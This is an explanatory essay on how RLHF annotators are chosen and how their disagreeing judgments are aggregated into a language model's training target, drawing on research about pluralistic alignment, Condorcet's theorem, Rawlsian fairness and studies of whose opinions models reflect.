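# Whose values a language model should serve: who the annotators are and how their judgments are combined

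## How annotators' judgments become a model's behaviour

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to follow a prompt. Developers first train it on an enormous body of human writing, a stage called pre-training. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a model with only this training tends to reproduce the patterns in that writing, including harmful and biased ones. Developers therefore train it further on people's judgments of which responses are better. The dominant technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

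Annotators are people whom a developer pays or invites to judge a model's responses. Those whose judgments enter a training set form the annotator pool. They often disagree, but they are training a single model, so an aggregation rule combines their judgments into one training target. Some developers choose this rule deliberately, while for others it is a by-product of the training formula. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, who want AI systems to take account of people whose values differ, disagree about whether to work on the pool or the rule.

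### One prompt, from annotator to model

Suppose a user writes that her father is about to retire and wants to move in with her. She asks whether she has to agree. One response tells her that the decision is hers and helps her refuse kindly. Another tells her that children owe their parents a home if they can provide one. Sensible people will disagree about which response is better, even when they all understand the question.

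*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes each step in how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, two suppliers of online labour. The contractors first wrote good responses to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. The later training steps started from the resulting model.

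The starting model then generated several responses to each new prompt, and an annotator ranked between four and nine of them from best to worst. A ranking of four responses yields six preference pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each pair consists of a prompt, the response the annotator preferred and the one ranked lower. The labelling interface encouraged annotators to mark responses of similar quality as ties, but the researchers dropped ties before training.

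When several annotators judge the same pair and disagree, the developer has to decide what to do. OpenAI mostly avoided that decision because, to save money, it had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each. The contractor who happened to get the question about the father would have decided it alone.

The next step is to train a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Training adjusts it until the responses annotators preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model converts the gap between two scores into the odds that an annotator would prefer one response to the other.

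In the last step the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started. The training looks for the model π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

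where r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, π_ref is the starting model, KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it was trained on, and without a restraint the language model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

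Annotators take no part in this last step. OpenAI ran it on about 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels, using the reward model's scores in place of the contractors' judgments.

### Explicit and implicit aggregation

Now let ten annotators compare the two responses about the father. Six prefer the first and four the second.

In explicit aggregation, the developer combines the annotators' judgments before training, usually by majority vote on each item. The data set then records only that the first response won. It doesn't show that four annotators disagreed, and the record would be the same if all ten had agreed. Coyne treats aggregation as a separate step in the RLHF process and notes that a developer could pass on the percentage of annotators who preferred each response instead of the winner.

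With implicit aggregation, the developer keeps all ten records and fits one reward model to everybody's labels. The model can give each response only one score, so the fitting has to strike some balance among the ten. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, call this "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that the balance nevertheless follows a known rule, Borda count, which orders responses by their average rate of winning against the other responses. OpenAI also aggregated implicitly, even though it collected only one label per comparison, because its contractors disagreed across prompts and one reward model had to fit them all.

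Keeping every label preserves information that a majority vote discards, since a six-to-four split produces a smaller gap in scores than a unanimous judgment. But the finished model may still favour the majority's response much more strongly than the annotators did. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution of the training objective above. Suppose annotators split six to four and the starting model is equally likely to give either response. If β is 1, the ideal trained model gives the majority's response 60 percent of the time, matching the annotators. If β is 0.1, it gives that response about 98 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues used a β of 0.02. Real training only approaches the ideal solution, but it can still turn a modest majority among annotators into a nearly fixed answer.

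Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced the method, observed that the exact solution expresses each response's score in terms of the language model's own probabilities. The score equals β times the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), plus a term that cancels when one compares two responses. Substituting this expression for the reward model's output gives a formula for training the language model directly on preference pairs. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens this training to ordinary supervised learning.

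DPO still aggregates annotators' judgments, because it keeps the same objective, the same penalty and the same Bradley–Terry assumption. It also keeps the same data format, in which each record holds a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, but doesn't identify the annotator. Two annotators who disagree about the father contribute records that push the model in opposite directions, and it ends up where the two balance.

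### Whom InstructGPT was trained to please

OpenAI chose its contractors using four criteria. The researchers labelled a set of prompts and responses for sensitive content and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. They did the same for rankings of responses. They also graded candidates' answers to delicate prompts from 1 to 7, and asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. This last question was a substitute for hiring by demographic group, which OpenAI could not legally do. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, with soft cutoffs at 75 percent agreement on both tasks and a grade of 6.

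The stated aim was to find people alert to harm and to the preferences of different groups. But a test of agreement with the researchers marks down careless candidates and careful ones with different values alike. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged the consequence: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They also wrote the annotators' instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Of the three roles Coyne distinguishes for annotators (extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence, and exercising authority on behalf of a population), this arrangement best fits the first.

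Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. A pool can be fairly international and still have been screened for agreement with one company's judgment, so its mix of nationalities doesn't establish that its values are diverse.

Even after screening, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. The researchers divided them into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four groups and used the models to predict the preferences of the fifth. The predictions were 69.6 percent accurate, against 72.4 percent for annotators whose labels had been used in training. A second set of contractors, who had taken no screening test and produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about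 the same rate as the first set. Replacing some contractors with others therefore made little difference. But the second set came from the same two suppliers, so the result is weak evidence about people those suppliers do not reach.

Since InstructGPT, developers have begun combining human judgments with other sources. In constitutional AI, which Conitzer and colleagues describe, people write a list of principles and a separate language model judges which of two responses fits them better. These judgments then train the reward model. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, finds a broader shift from people producing labels to people checking labels proposed by a machine, and to AI judges that work without a person. People still have to write the principles and decide whose objections count.

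### Widening the pool or changing the rule

One response is that models reflect narrow pools of annotators, so developers should widen them. Munir and colleagues gather many studies in which annotators' backgrounds and experience affect how they label, particularly on subjects such as hate speech. They argue that the make-up of the pool sets the norms of the models trained on its labels. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) compares building a preference data set to running a survey, where a skewed sample gives skewed results. Outsiders can seldom check the sample. The paper cites an analysis which found that the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting on annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

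A "wider" pool of annotators can be more representative or more diverse. A representative pool matches the make-up of a stated population, while a diverse pool contains a wide range of relevant differences, whatever their share in the population. For example, a religious minority that makes up 2 percent of a country would have about 20 members in a representative pool of 1,000 annotators, and one at most in a pool the size of OpenAI's. A developer who wants to learn what the minority thinks might recruit 200 of its members, which makes the pool more diverse but less representative. The average over the representative pool estimates the average opinion of the country, but the average over the more diverse pool doesn't estimate the opinion of any particular population unless the developer reweights it.

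The rival position is that recruiting a wide pool of annotators is wasted effort if the next step removes their disagreement. Xu and colleagues cite a finding that annotators disagreed on over 30 percent of the examples in two public preference data sets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and that pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Munir and colleagues argue that majority voting silences minorities, and that developers can improve the usual statistics of annotator agreement by removing dissenters. Their thematic review of the literature does not, however, measure how much of the harm comes from voting and how much from recruitment. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) provides more direct evidence from an experiment in which five ways of handling the same disagreement produced measurably different models.

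A model can also match people's average judgment while misrepresenting the groups they belong to. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size. In one group 80 percent choose option A, and in the other 20 percent do. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still matches the overall figure of 50 percent. The example shows only that such an error is possible, but a developer who looked at the overall figure alone would miss it, however many annotators they recruited.

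The two positions are compatible. Xu and colleagues ask developers both to recruit a pool that reflects the target population and to stop merging its labels. Ouyang and colleagues had already conceded both points in 2022, writing that their contractors did not represent everyone the model would affect, and that the average annotator's preference might be the wrong target anyway, for example when a text mostly affects a minority group. The remaining dispute is over which step limits the result, and under what conditions.

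The father's question shows why the answer can vary. If nobody in the pool thinks that children owe their parents a home, no aggregation rule can recover that view from the labels, and only recruiting people who hold it will help. If the developer raises the share who hold it from one in ten to three in ten, a majority vote of the whole pool gives the same result as before. A single fitted score still ranks the other response first, but by a narrower gap. A smaller increase, from 45 to 55 percent, reverses the majority vote even though the rule is the same.

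## Deciding what standing the annotators have

When the share of annotators who think that children owe their parents a home rises from 45 to 55 percent, the result of a majority vote reverses. Whether this improves the model depends on why the developer consulted annotators. If the company wanted them to apply its own policy, it may have hired the wrong people. If it wanted to know what the country thinks, the change is an improvement as long as most of the country agrees. And if it promised the public a binding say, it has to accept the result.

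Coyne finds that developers seldom make clear which of these they mean. He argues that the choice of annotators, the instructions, the quality checks and the aggregation rule all depend on that.

### Extension, evidence and authority

In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. The right recruit tends to answer as the designers would, so it makes sense to test candidates against answers the designers wrote and drop those who keep diverging from them. If two annotators disagree, at least one has misjudged what the designers want, so the developer can treat the disagreement as noise and take a majority vote. The developer can also overrule the vote, because the annotators' answer has no weight of its own. Coyne thinks calls for a diverse or representative pool are misplaced here.

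In the evidence role, annotators tell the developer something it doesn't already know, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe. For factual questions like this, the developer should recruit people with relevant knowledge. Agreement among them is a good sign, and a majority vote is defensible, because they are all trying to find the same answer. If the question is whether a response will hurt somebody, the people it would hurt may have the relevant knowledge. Including a wide range of annotators then matters more than matching each group's share of the population.

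Annotators can also supply evidence about a community's views, such as whether its members find a word offensive. This works like an opinion poll, so the pool should represent the community, and the annotators need no special qualification. Coyne allows that a few people may be unusually good at reading public opinion, but treats a representative sample as the default. High agreement doesn't show that the data is good, since the community itself may be divided. The developer should train on the percentage who gave each answer, because that split is what it set out to measure.

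In the authority role, the annotators' judgment binds the developer because of who they are, whether or not they are right. Coyne compares such a pool to a "mini-legislature". He requires that its members be a random or representative selection of the population and that the company consent to their authority. A lone contractor labelling the question about the father meets neither condition. Annotators should also know what they are deciding, so Coyne suggests asking them whether the system should be able to produce a response, not just whether the response is offensive. Screening them for agreement with the designers would destroy the independence that gives their judgment authority. Whether to average their judgments when they disagree is then a question of fairness, which the role alone doesn't settle.

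One prompt can call for annotators in several roles. Whether the law obliges the daughter to house her father is a question of fact, and so is whether her community would think badly of her for refusing, though that fact is about other people's opinions. Neither fact settles whether the model should take a side. Reasonable people will go on disagreeing about that, and Coyne would leave such questions to the designers or to a representative body. He favours letting the designers decide the tone of the reply, since it is their product and nobody else has much standing. He therefore recommends collecting separate judgments on separate aspects of a response, each with its own pool of annotators and its own rule for combining their judgments. This costs more, and he concedes that somebody still has to decide how much each aspect counts when they conflict.

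Annotators can have authority while their judgments also serve as evidence. A jury's verdict, for example, deserves respect both because juries tend to get the facts right and because the court chose the jurors at random. But annotators can't both have authority and act as an extension of the designers, because they would have to be independent of the designers and answerable to them at the same time.

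### Pipelines that defeat themselves

Coyne calls a training pipeline self-defeating when some of its features undermine the purpose of others. One of his examples is a developer who recruits annotators to learn which harms different people experience and then averages their judgments.

Suppose 100 annotators judge a response, and eight recognise a phrase in it as a coded insult to people like them. A majority vote records the response as harmless. An average gives it a harm score of 0.08, the same score it would get if eight annotators had pressed the wrong button by mistake. With either method, the developer discards information about the insult that it paid to collect.

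This is the clearest version of the complaint that a diverse pool changes little if the next step removes its disagreement. But whether the complaint holds depends on why the developer wanted variety. If the annotators are estimating a fact and the aim was to stop them all making the same mistake, averaging lets their different errors cancel out. A representative body that has to reach one decision may also fairly take a vote after hearing everyone. The complaint holds when the minority's answers carry information that the majority lacks, or when the developer set out to study the disagreement itself.

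The real cases Coyne documents are milder, and he calls them minor. OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT mostly suits the extension role, but its question about recognising sensitive speech suits the evidence role. Researchers at Anthropic did roughly the reverse in 2022. They let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them for agreement. But they also ran a Slack channel to discuss hard cases, which mixed the researchers' views into the annotators' own. These examples show that developers mix the roles, but Coyne leaves the question of how much this harms a model to future research.

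Vague instructions also leave annotators to decide whose standards to apply. InstructGPT's annotators had to make sure that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator could take that as a request for company policy, her own opinion or her community's standards. Coyne suspects that this partly explains why annotators so often disagree. If so, some of the disagreement in preference data comes from people answering different questions, and a developer who preserves all of it will preserve that confusion too.

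Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare annotators to judges, who also apply abstract principles that can conflict in a given case. One annotator might rank calming an anxious patient above another goal, and a second might rank it below. Judges' discretion is open to scrutiny, but developers leave annotators a great deal of discretion that nobody examines. Buyl and colleagues warn of "alignment-washing", in which the alignment process creates a false impression of ethical compliance. Coyne has a similar worry about companies that say they defer to experts or the public but keep control of the result. If the model then causes harm, the annotators appear responsible, although most of the responsibility still lies with the company.

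### When the majority is probably right

The best argument for taking a majority vote comes from a theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right. An odd number n of annotators answer independently, and each is right with probability p. The probability that the majority is right is

$$P=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{\,n-k}$$

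which adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half of them are right. If p is above one half, P is greater than p for any group of three or more and approaches 1 as the group grows. With p at 60 percent, 11 annotators produce a correct majority about 75 percent of the time and 101 annotators about 98 percent of the time. A crowd of mediocre judges can therefore outperform a good one.

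The theorem also implies that adding annotators makes the majority less accurate when each annotator is wrong more often than right. If each is right 40 percent of the time, the majority of 101 annotators is right only about 2 percent of the time.

Shared bias weakens the result even when the average annotator is competent. Suppose every annotator gets the same fifth of the questions wrong because of a shared mistake, such as an outdated belief about a medicine, and is independently right 75 percent of the time on the rest. Each annotator is still right 60 percent of the time overall. But the majority now gets nearly all the other questions right and that fifth wrong, so it is right 80 percent of the time instead of 98, and adding a thousand annotators with the same bias would not raise that figure.

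Recruiting people with different blind spots can raise it, which is one argument for a diverse pool even on factual questions. Conitzer and colleagues argue more generally that input from diverse people makes it less likely that something important goes unnoticed. But the aggregation rule limits the benefit. If the developer replaces 40 of the 101 annotators with people who always see the trap, the majority still gets the trap questions wrong, by 61 votes to 40. To change the majority's answer, the developer must bring in at least 51 such people or give their votes extra weight.

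The same arithmetic has a different meaning when annotators report on a community's views. In a random sample of 101 people from a large population that splits 60 to 40, the larger side will win the vote about 98 percent of the time. A majority vote therefore reliably identifies the larger side, but it just as reliably removes the smaller side's view from the data, even though nobody on that side has made a mistake. The theorem doesn't apply where there is no right answer, as with the tone of a reply, because no annotator has a probability of being right.

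Annotators' standing is harder to decide on moral questions. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, reject one argument for trusting a crowd with them, which is that people who judge clear moral cases well might be able to train a system to judge controversial ones, just as people who label clear photographs correctly can train a system to recognise blurred ones. Part of the difficulty is that a biopsy can settle a dispute between two dermatologists about a mole, but nothing comparable settles most moral disputes. Even if moral questions have right answers, a developer has no independent way to learn whether its annotators are right 60 percent of the time or 40. By Condorcet's theorem, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right in the first case and wrong in the second.

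### Fair terms for people who disagree

If nobody can verify which moral answers are right, a developer needs another reason for people to accept its model's answers. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, looks for that reason in political philosophy. He doubts that any current moral theory captures the whole truth, since each of the main Western candidates has implausible implications or leaves too much undecided. Even someone who found the true theory could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument. The philosopher John Rawls called this lasting disagreement among sensible people the fact of reasonable pluralism. Building one moral doctrine into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reject it, which Gabriel regards as a form of domination. He concludes that the task is to find principles that people with different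 moralities can accept as fair.

He considers three ways to find them. One is to look for principles that people already accept, though for different reasons. Human rights are his main candidate, because religious believers, contract theorists and people concerned with welfare can all endorse them. But rights against violence and interference, which have the widest support, rule out little. Rights to goods such as health care and education would give more guidance but have less support. A model could not use either kind to decide which response about the father is better.

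Another is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or social position. Gabriel expects that they would require AI to be safe and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of this in five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants who did not know their own position were more likely than those who did to choose AI principles favouring the worst-off, and to stand by that choice on reflection. Greater concern for fairness explained the difference, while political orientation and attitudes to risk did not. This gives some reason to think that a person will judge differently when asked for a rule than when asked for a preference, but the studies did not test this on pairs of model responses.

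The remaining option is to combine people's views by a fair procedure. Gabriel distinguishes two ways of doing this that RLHF tends to blur. A system can continually add up people's preferences, or people can discuss and vote on the principles that will govern it. He is sceptical of the first because people's preferences are often inconsistent and are an unreliable guide to what they want, and because summing them ignores who gains and who loses. Voting on principles has the advantage that people have endorsed the result, but someone must still decide who votes and by what method, which is the same problem of choosing a pool and a rule at a higher level.

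In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue against defining the goal of alignment as following human intentions or as being helpful, honest and harmless. They object that both definitions give too little guidance when several parties are involved, and too little weight to the need to justify a system to the people it affects. They propose that AI systems should instead follow principles produced by fair processes.

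For the question about the father, people who disagree about family duty might accept a principle that the model should explain both views and leave the decision to the daughter. That would avoid choosing between the two original responses. It isn't perfectly neutral, though, because it treats housing a parent as optional, which some people believe it is not.

Schuster and Kilov doubt that present methods achieve this kind of justification. They accept that people can have political reasons to abide by a decision they think wrong, as they do after losing an election. But they argue that collecting the public's judgments is not enough to make a system's decisions legitimate, and they extend the criticism to RLHF and constitutional AI. Their main concern is AI that allocates medical resources, sentences suspects or decides whom a car endangers. Legitimacy matters less when a chatbot gives advice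 the user can ignore, though a chatbot that advises millions of people in the same way has some of the influence those systems have.

### Majority rule and the people who always lose

Gabriel lists several defences of majority rule that do not depend on the majority being right. One person, one vote treats people as equals. More people live under rules they chose than if a minority decided. And a democratic process can make a principle binding on people who voted against it, which a good argument alone could not do.

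These defences are stronger when different people lose each time. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when people vote on a range of issues and have other chances to win. Suppose a developer has to settle 100 contested questions and the population splits 60 to 40 on each. A typical person wins about 60 of them if the majority is made up of different people each time, but if the same 60 percent always wins, the other 40 percent win none. People who disagree with the majority about an ageing father may well disagree about marriage, obedience and religion too, so the second case is a realistic danger for a single model that serves everybody.

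The average number of wins per person is 60 in both cases, so here too the average doesn't show who loses. Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, connect this problem with what John Stuart Mill called the tyranny of the majority. Drawing on Rawls's concern for the worst-off, they propose measuring a preference model's error separately for each annotator and looking at the one it serves worst. A model that is wrong 10 percent of the time for nine annotators and 60 percent of the time for the tenth has an average error of 15 percent. A model that is wrong 20 percent of the time for all ten has a higher average error but is better by Rawls's standard. They found unequal performance between users in data on generated images, Montreal street views and jokes, but did not study language models.

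The annotator whom a model serves worst may belong to a neglected minority, but may also be careless or hold a view that nobody should accommodate. A developer who wants to protect minorities by looking after the worst-served annotator therefore has to decide which minority views have a claim to protection.

### Views with no claim to be preserved

Many defenders of pluralism accept that some views can be excluded. Gabriel writes that designers may need to build in constraints against oppressive practices, even ones that a society widely supports. Schuster and Kilov define reasonable moral disagreement as disagreement between coherent outlooks that respect individual rights, freedom of thought and other people's ideas of a good life. By that standard, the view that children owe their parents a home is reasonable, but the view that a daughter must obey her father while a son may do as he likes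 is much harder to defend, because it denies women equal standing. On this account, a developer may leave the second view out of the aggregation no matter how many annotators hold it.

One objection is that this standard is itself liberal, and some of the people it excludes would reject it. Whoever applies it exercises power over them before any vote takes place. The exclusion still seems justified in clear cases, because counting a preference for another person's subordination would undermine the equality that gives everyone a vote. But a developer could stretch the exclusion to cover views it merely dislikes. Publishing a narrow list of exclusions would at least allow outsiders to object.

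A more ambitious position is that moral correctness should outrank anybody's preferences. If most annotators in some past society had approved of slavery, a model that faithfully reflected their views would have been wrong. Gabriel likewise warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, because past societies accepted grave injustices and ours may be doing the same. But it is still unclear who should correct the majority. Schuster and Kilov describe MedEthEx, an early system that learned medical ethics from a single ethicist. It could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, and professional ethicists disagree about both general principles and particular cases.

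In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Baum and Steingrüber (2025) compare rule by the people affected with rule by moral experts. They conclude that neither is adequate alone and that democratic procedures are harder to defend than people usually suppose. They propose combining expert judgment and public participation with institutional safeguards against any one party taking control. For an annotation project, the moral-error argument supports keeping a minority's objections on record and reopening old decisions. It gives much weaker support for letting a company's staff override annotators whenever the staff feel sure.

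### Claims from outside the pool

The annotators are rarely the people with most at stake. In the running example, the daughter has to live with the advice, and so does her father, who isn't part of the conversation and never agreed to use the model. Conitzer and colleagues define the stakeholders as everyone the system will affect and treat annotators as a sample of them. Some stakeholders, such as small children and animals, can't state preferences that a developer could use, so somebody has to speak for them. Gabriel counts people not yet born as possible claimants too. A sample of adult users would include none of these groups, however carefully it was drawn.

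Claims also differ in strength. Most voting rules treat every ballot alike, but Conitzer and colleagues point out that a developer might reasonably give more weight to experienced annotators, or less to annotators who have influenced one another. Unequal weights are easy to justify when annotators supply evidence, but they need a special reason when annotators hold authority as equals. One possible reason comes from *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. By Broome's standard, the father's interest should count for more than the vote of an annotator who has never met him, because he could lose his home life and she loses nothing if the model ignores her opinion.

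The developer has a claim too. Coyne mentions a company's property rights, its reputation and perhaps an interest in free speech, since the model speaks to users in its name. He thinks these matter most for style and much less for political controversies. Accountability is another argument for leaving more decisions with the company than a supporter of democratic control might like. If annotators hold real authority, the company can blame them when the model does harm, and it may become hard to hold anyone responsible.

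### Which disagreements deserve to be kept

*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) offers a way to decide which disagreements a developer should keep. It uses the term "perspectival homogenization" for any step in building a system that unjustifiably removes or weakens relevant disagreement. This can happen when developers choose annotators, if they recruit too few people with a given perspective, or when they combine and publish the judgments, if they take a majority vote or an average or release only the combined labels.

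The definition depends heavily on the words "relevant" and "unjustifiably", and Fazelpour and Fleisher say that not every minority position is worth preserving. They would preserve a disagreement if it can improve what the group knows. People with different backgrounds bring different knowledge to a complex task and make fewer of the same errors, though this matters little for routine work. People who argue with one another have to give reasons and look for evidence. Disagreement is also evidence about how confident anyone should be.

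This last consideration applies even to plain questions of fact, where Coyne thinks a single majority label is usually enough. If 101 independent annotators are each right 60 percent of the time, and both answers were equally likely at the outset, a 61-to-40 majority is more than 99.9 percent likely to be right, while a 51-to-50 majority is only 60 percent likely to be right. A majority label doesn't record that difference, so Fazelpour and Fleisher have the stronger argument on this point.

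Fazelpour and Fleisher also draw on standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy, to explain why some minorities see harms that others miss. A standpoint is a set of concepts and skills that people develop by reflecting together on a form of oppression and resisting it. Members of the oppressed group are more likely to acquire it, but they aren't born with it, and outsiders can sometimes gain it. A developer that fills a demographic quota may therefore hire nobody with the relevant insight and not realise it. They recommend working with community leaders, civil society organisations and advocacy groups. This helps developers find informed people, although an organisation's leaders may hold firmer views than the community they represent.

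Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that more diversity and a better aggregation rule won't recover the full benefit if annotators work alone. They imagine an evaluator who spots a privacy risk because she knows of other data sets that an attacker could combine with the model's output. Her colleagues might change their minds if she could explain the risk to them, but if she can only submit a label, they learn nothing from her and the developer may dismiss her as an outlier.

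Letting annotators talk has a drawback, however, because Condorcet's theorem assumes independent judgments, and people in a discussion can lead one another astray. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest that developers could instead ask each annotator for a justification along with the label. If annotators submit both before they see anyone else's, their judgments stay independent, and the developer can still discover that a lone dissenter knew something the others did not.

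Their test covers only disagreements that bear on knowledge. They set political reasons aside without denying them. Two annotators may know all the same facts about the retiring father, understand each other's reasons, and still disagree about what his daughter owes him. Neither can learn anything from the other, so the case for keeping both views must rest on each person's claim to fair treatment.

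## Recruiting the pool

A developer who accepts that people on both sides of the father's question deserve fair treatment has to recruit annotators from each side. The strongest argument for changing the pool is that an aggregation rule can only combine judgments that someone has collected.

A short calculation shows how much an omission can cost. Let s be the share of the population that the pool leaves out, and a the fraction of everyone else who hold some view. The fraction v of the whole population that holds it can then be anywhere in the range

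$$(1-s)\,a \;\le\; v \;\le\; (1-s)\,a+s$$

because the missing people might all reject the view or all share it. If the pool leaves out a fifth of the population and 60 percent of the rest think the daughter may refuse, the true figure is somewhere between 48 and 68 percent. The developer can't even tell which side has the majority. Hiring ten times as many annotators of the same kind gives a better estimate of a, but the range stays 20 points wide. The developer has to ask some of the missing people or assume that they resemble the rest.

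### Whose opinions the models match

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find out who was missing. It put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, then compared the probability each model gave each answer with the answers of the public and of 60 demographic groups. Those models are now outdated, but researchers still use the approach.

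The score depends on how much probability would have to move, and over how many steps of the scale, to turn the model's answers into the group's. A perfect match scores 1. If everyone in a group picks the first of four options, a model that always picks the second scores 0.67 and a model that always picks the last scores 0.

All 60 groups matched the public better than any model did. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats were from Republicans on climate change. OpenAI's davinci, which had only pre-training, scored 0.772 for its match with very conservative people and 0.768 for its match with very liberal people. text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, scored 0.661 with the very conservative group and 0.711 with the very liberal group, so the match fell about twice as much for conservatives. It also fell more for people earning under $30,000 than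 for people earning over $100,000.

Annotators can't fully explain whose opinions a language model matches. The groups that OpenAI's feedback-trained models matched best did resemble the InstructGPT contractors, who were mostly young and educated, with hardly any over 65. But Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that annotators caused the match, because OpenAI had not disclosed who labelled the data for its commercial models. AI21's feedback-trained model had much the same profile as the models without such training, so feedback doesn't always change whose opinions a model matches. All nine models, including those with only pre-training, matched people over 65 poorly. text-davinci-003 also tended to put over 99 percent of its probability on a single answer, such as approval of Joe Biden, though no large group of people is that unanimous. Recruiting a wider pool of annotators would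 not fix a training method that turns a modest majority into near certainty.

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared the answers of ten commercial models with those of 50,116 people surveyed in 29 European countries and Israel. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, and two of the ten were the same Mistral model at different reasoning settings. The researchers used 47 of the survey's questions, on subjects such as trust, climate change and personal values. They asked each model every question 20 times, took its most common answer, and gave every respondent a score from 0 to 1 for how close the model's answers came to their own.

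The ten models came from companies in the United States, Europe and China, but they still matched educated and well-off people best. On average, match scores were about 0.04 higher for people who found it easiest to live on their household income than for those who found it hardest. Protestants scored about 0.05 higher than Muslims, and Swedes 0.09 higher than Bulgarians. The gap between men and women was only 0.01. The earlier finding about age held up less well, because different models matched different generations.

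These gaps are modest. The best-matching model scored 0.16 higher on average than the worst. Some of that difference may be an artefact, because a model that picks the middle of the scale is never very far from anyone's answer. Wightman and colleagues also suspect that questions about gender equality and same-sex couples account for part of the lower match with religious people. The models mostly answered these in favour of equal rights or declined to answer. Whether a developer should want to close that part of the gap depends on which views it has decided to exclude.

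The result about countries matters more for recruitment. The gaps between countries hardly changed when the researchers reweighted each country's respondents to the same mix of 15 characteristics, so differences in education, income and religion seem to explain little of them. A developer who recruited only in Sweden, but matched the whole of Europe on education and religion, would probably still miss something that distinguishes Bulgarians.

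Neither study varied who the annotators were, so neither can show that a wider pool would have closed the gaps. Testing that requires giving the same items to different people.

### Giving different people the same items

Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, did this with online news comments. A contractor recruited three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Candidates had to pass a test on labelling toxic comments, but the researchers left out ambiguous comments about the two minorities so that the test wouldn't dictate the answers they wanted to study. Each pool then gave five ratings to each of 25,500 comments. The researchers had chosen two thirds of these comments for mentioning one of the minorities.

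On average, the pools rated comments similarly. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times the LGBTQ pool's and did not differ significantly from the African American pool's. The largest gap was on threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times the African American pool's. But on about 12 percent of comments, a minority pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. The minority pool's rating was lower about as often as it was higher, so these differences cancel in the overall average.

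One comment complained that people can say whatever they like about minorities but that the Republican Party "draws the line on white women". Everyone who rated it in the control pool called it toxic, and nobody in the African American pool did. Another comment pointedly remarked that a killer was black and his victims white, and the ratings were reversed. The researchers picked these extreme cases afterwards. An average of five ratings is also noisy, so two pools drawn from the same group would differ by a point on some comments, and part of the 12 percent is due to chance.

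Goyal and colleagues also trained a toxicity classifier on each pool's labels and tested how often it ranked a toxic example above a harmless one. On HateCheck, a public test of hate-speech detection, the LGBTQ pool's classifier did so 79 percent of the time, the control pool's 75 percent and the African American pool's 71 percent. On a public set of news comments the order was reversed, with 87, 90 and 91 percent respectively. So the choice of pool changes the trained model. Which pool gives the "best" model depends on who labelled the test, and the general annotators who label the usual tests have no special authority to decide which is best.

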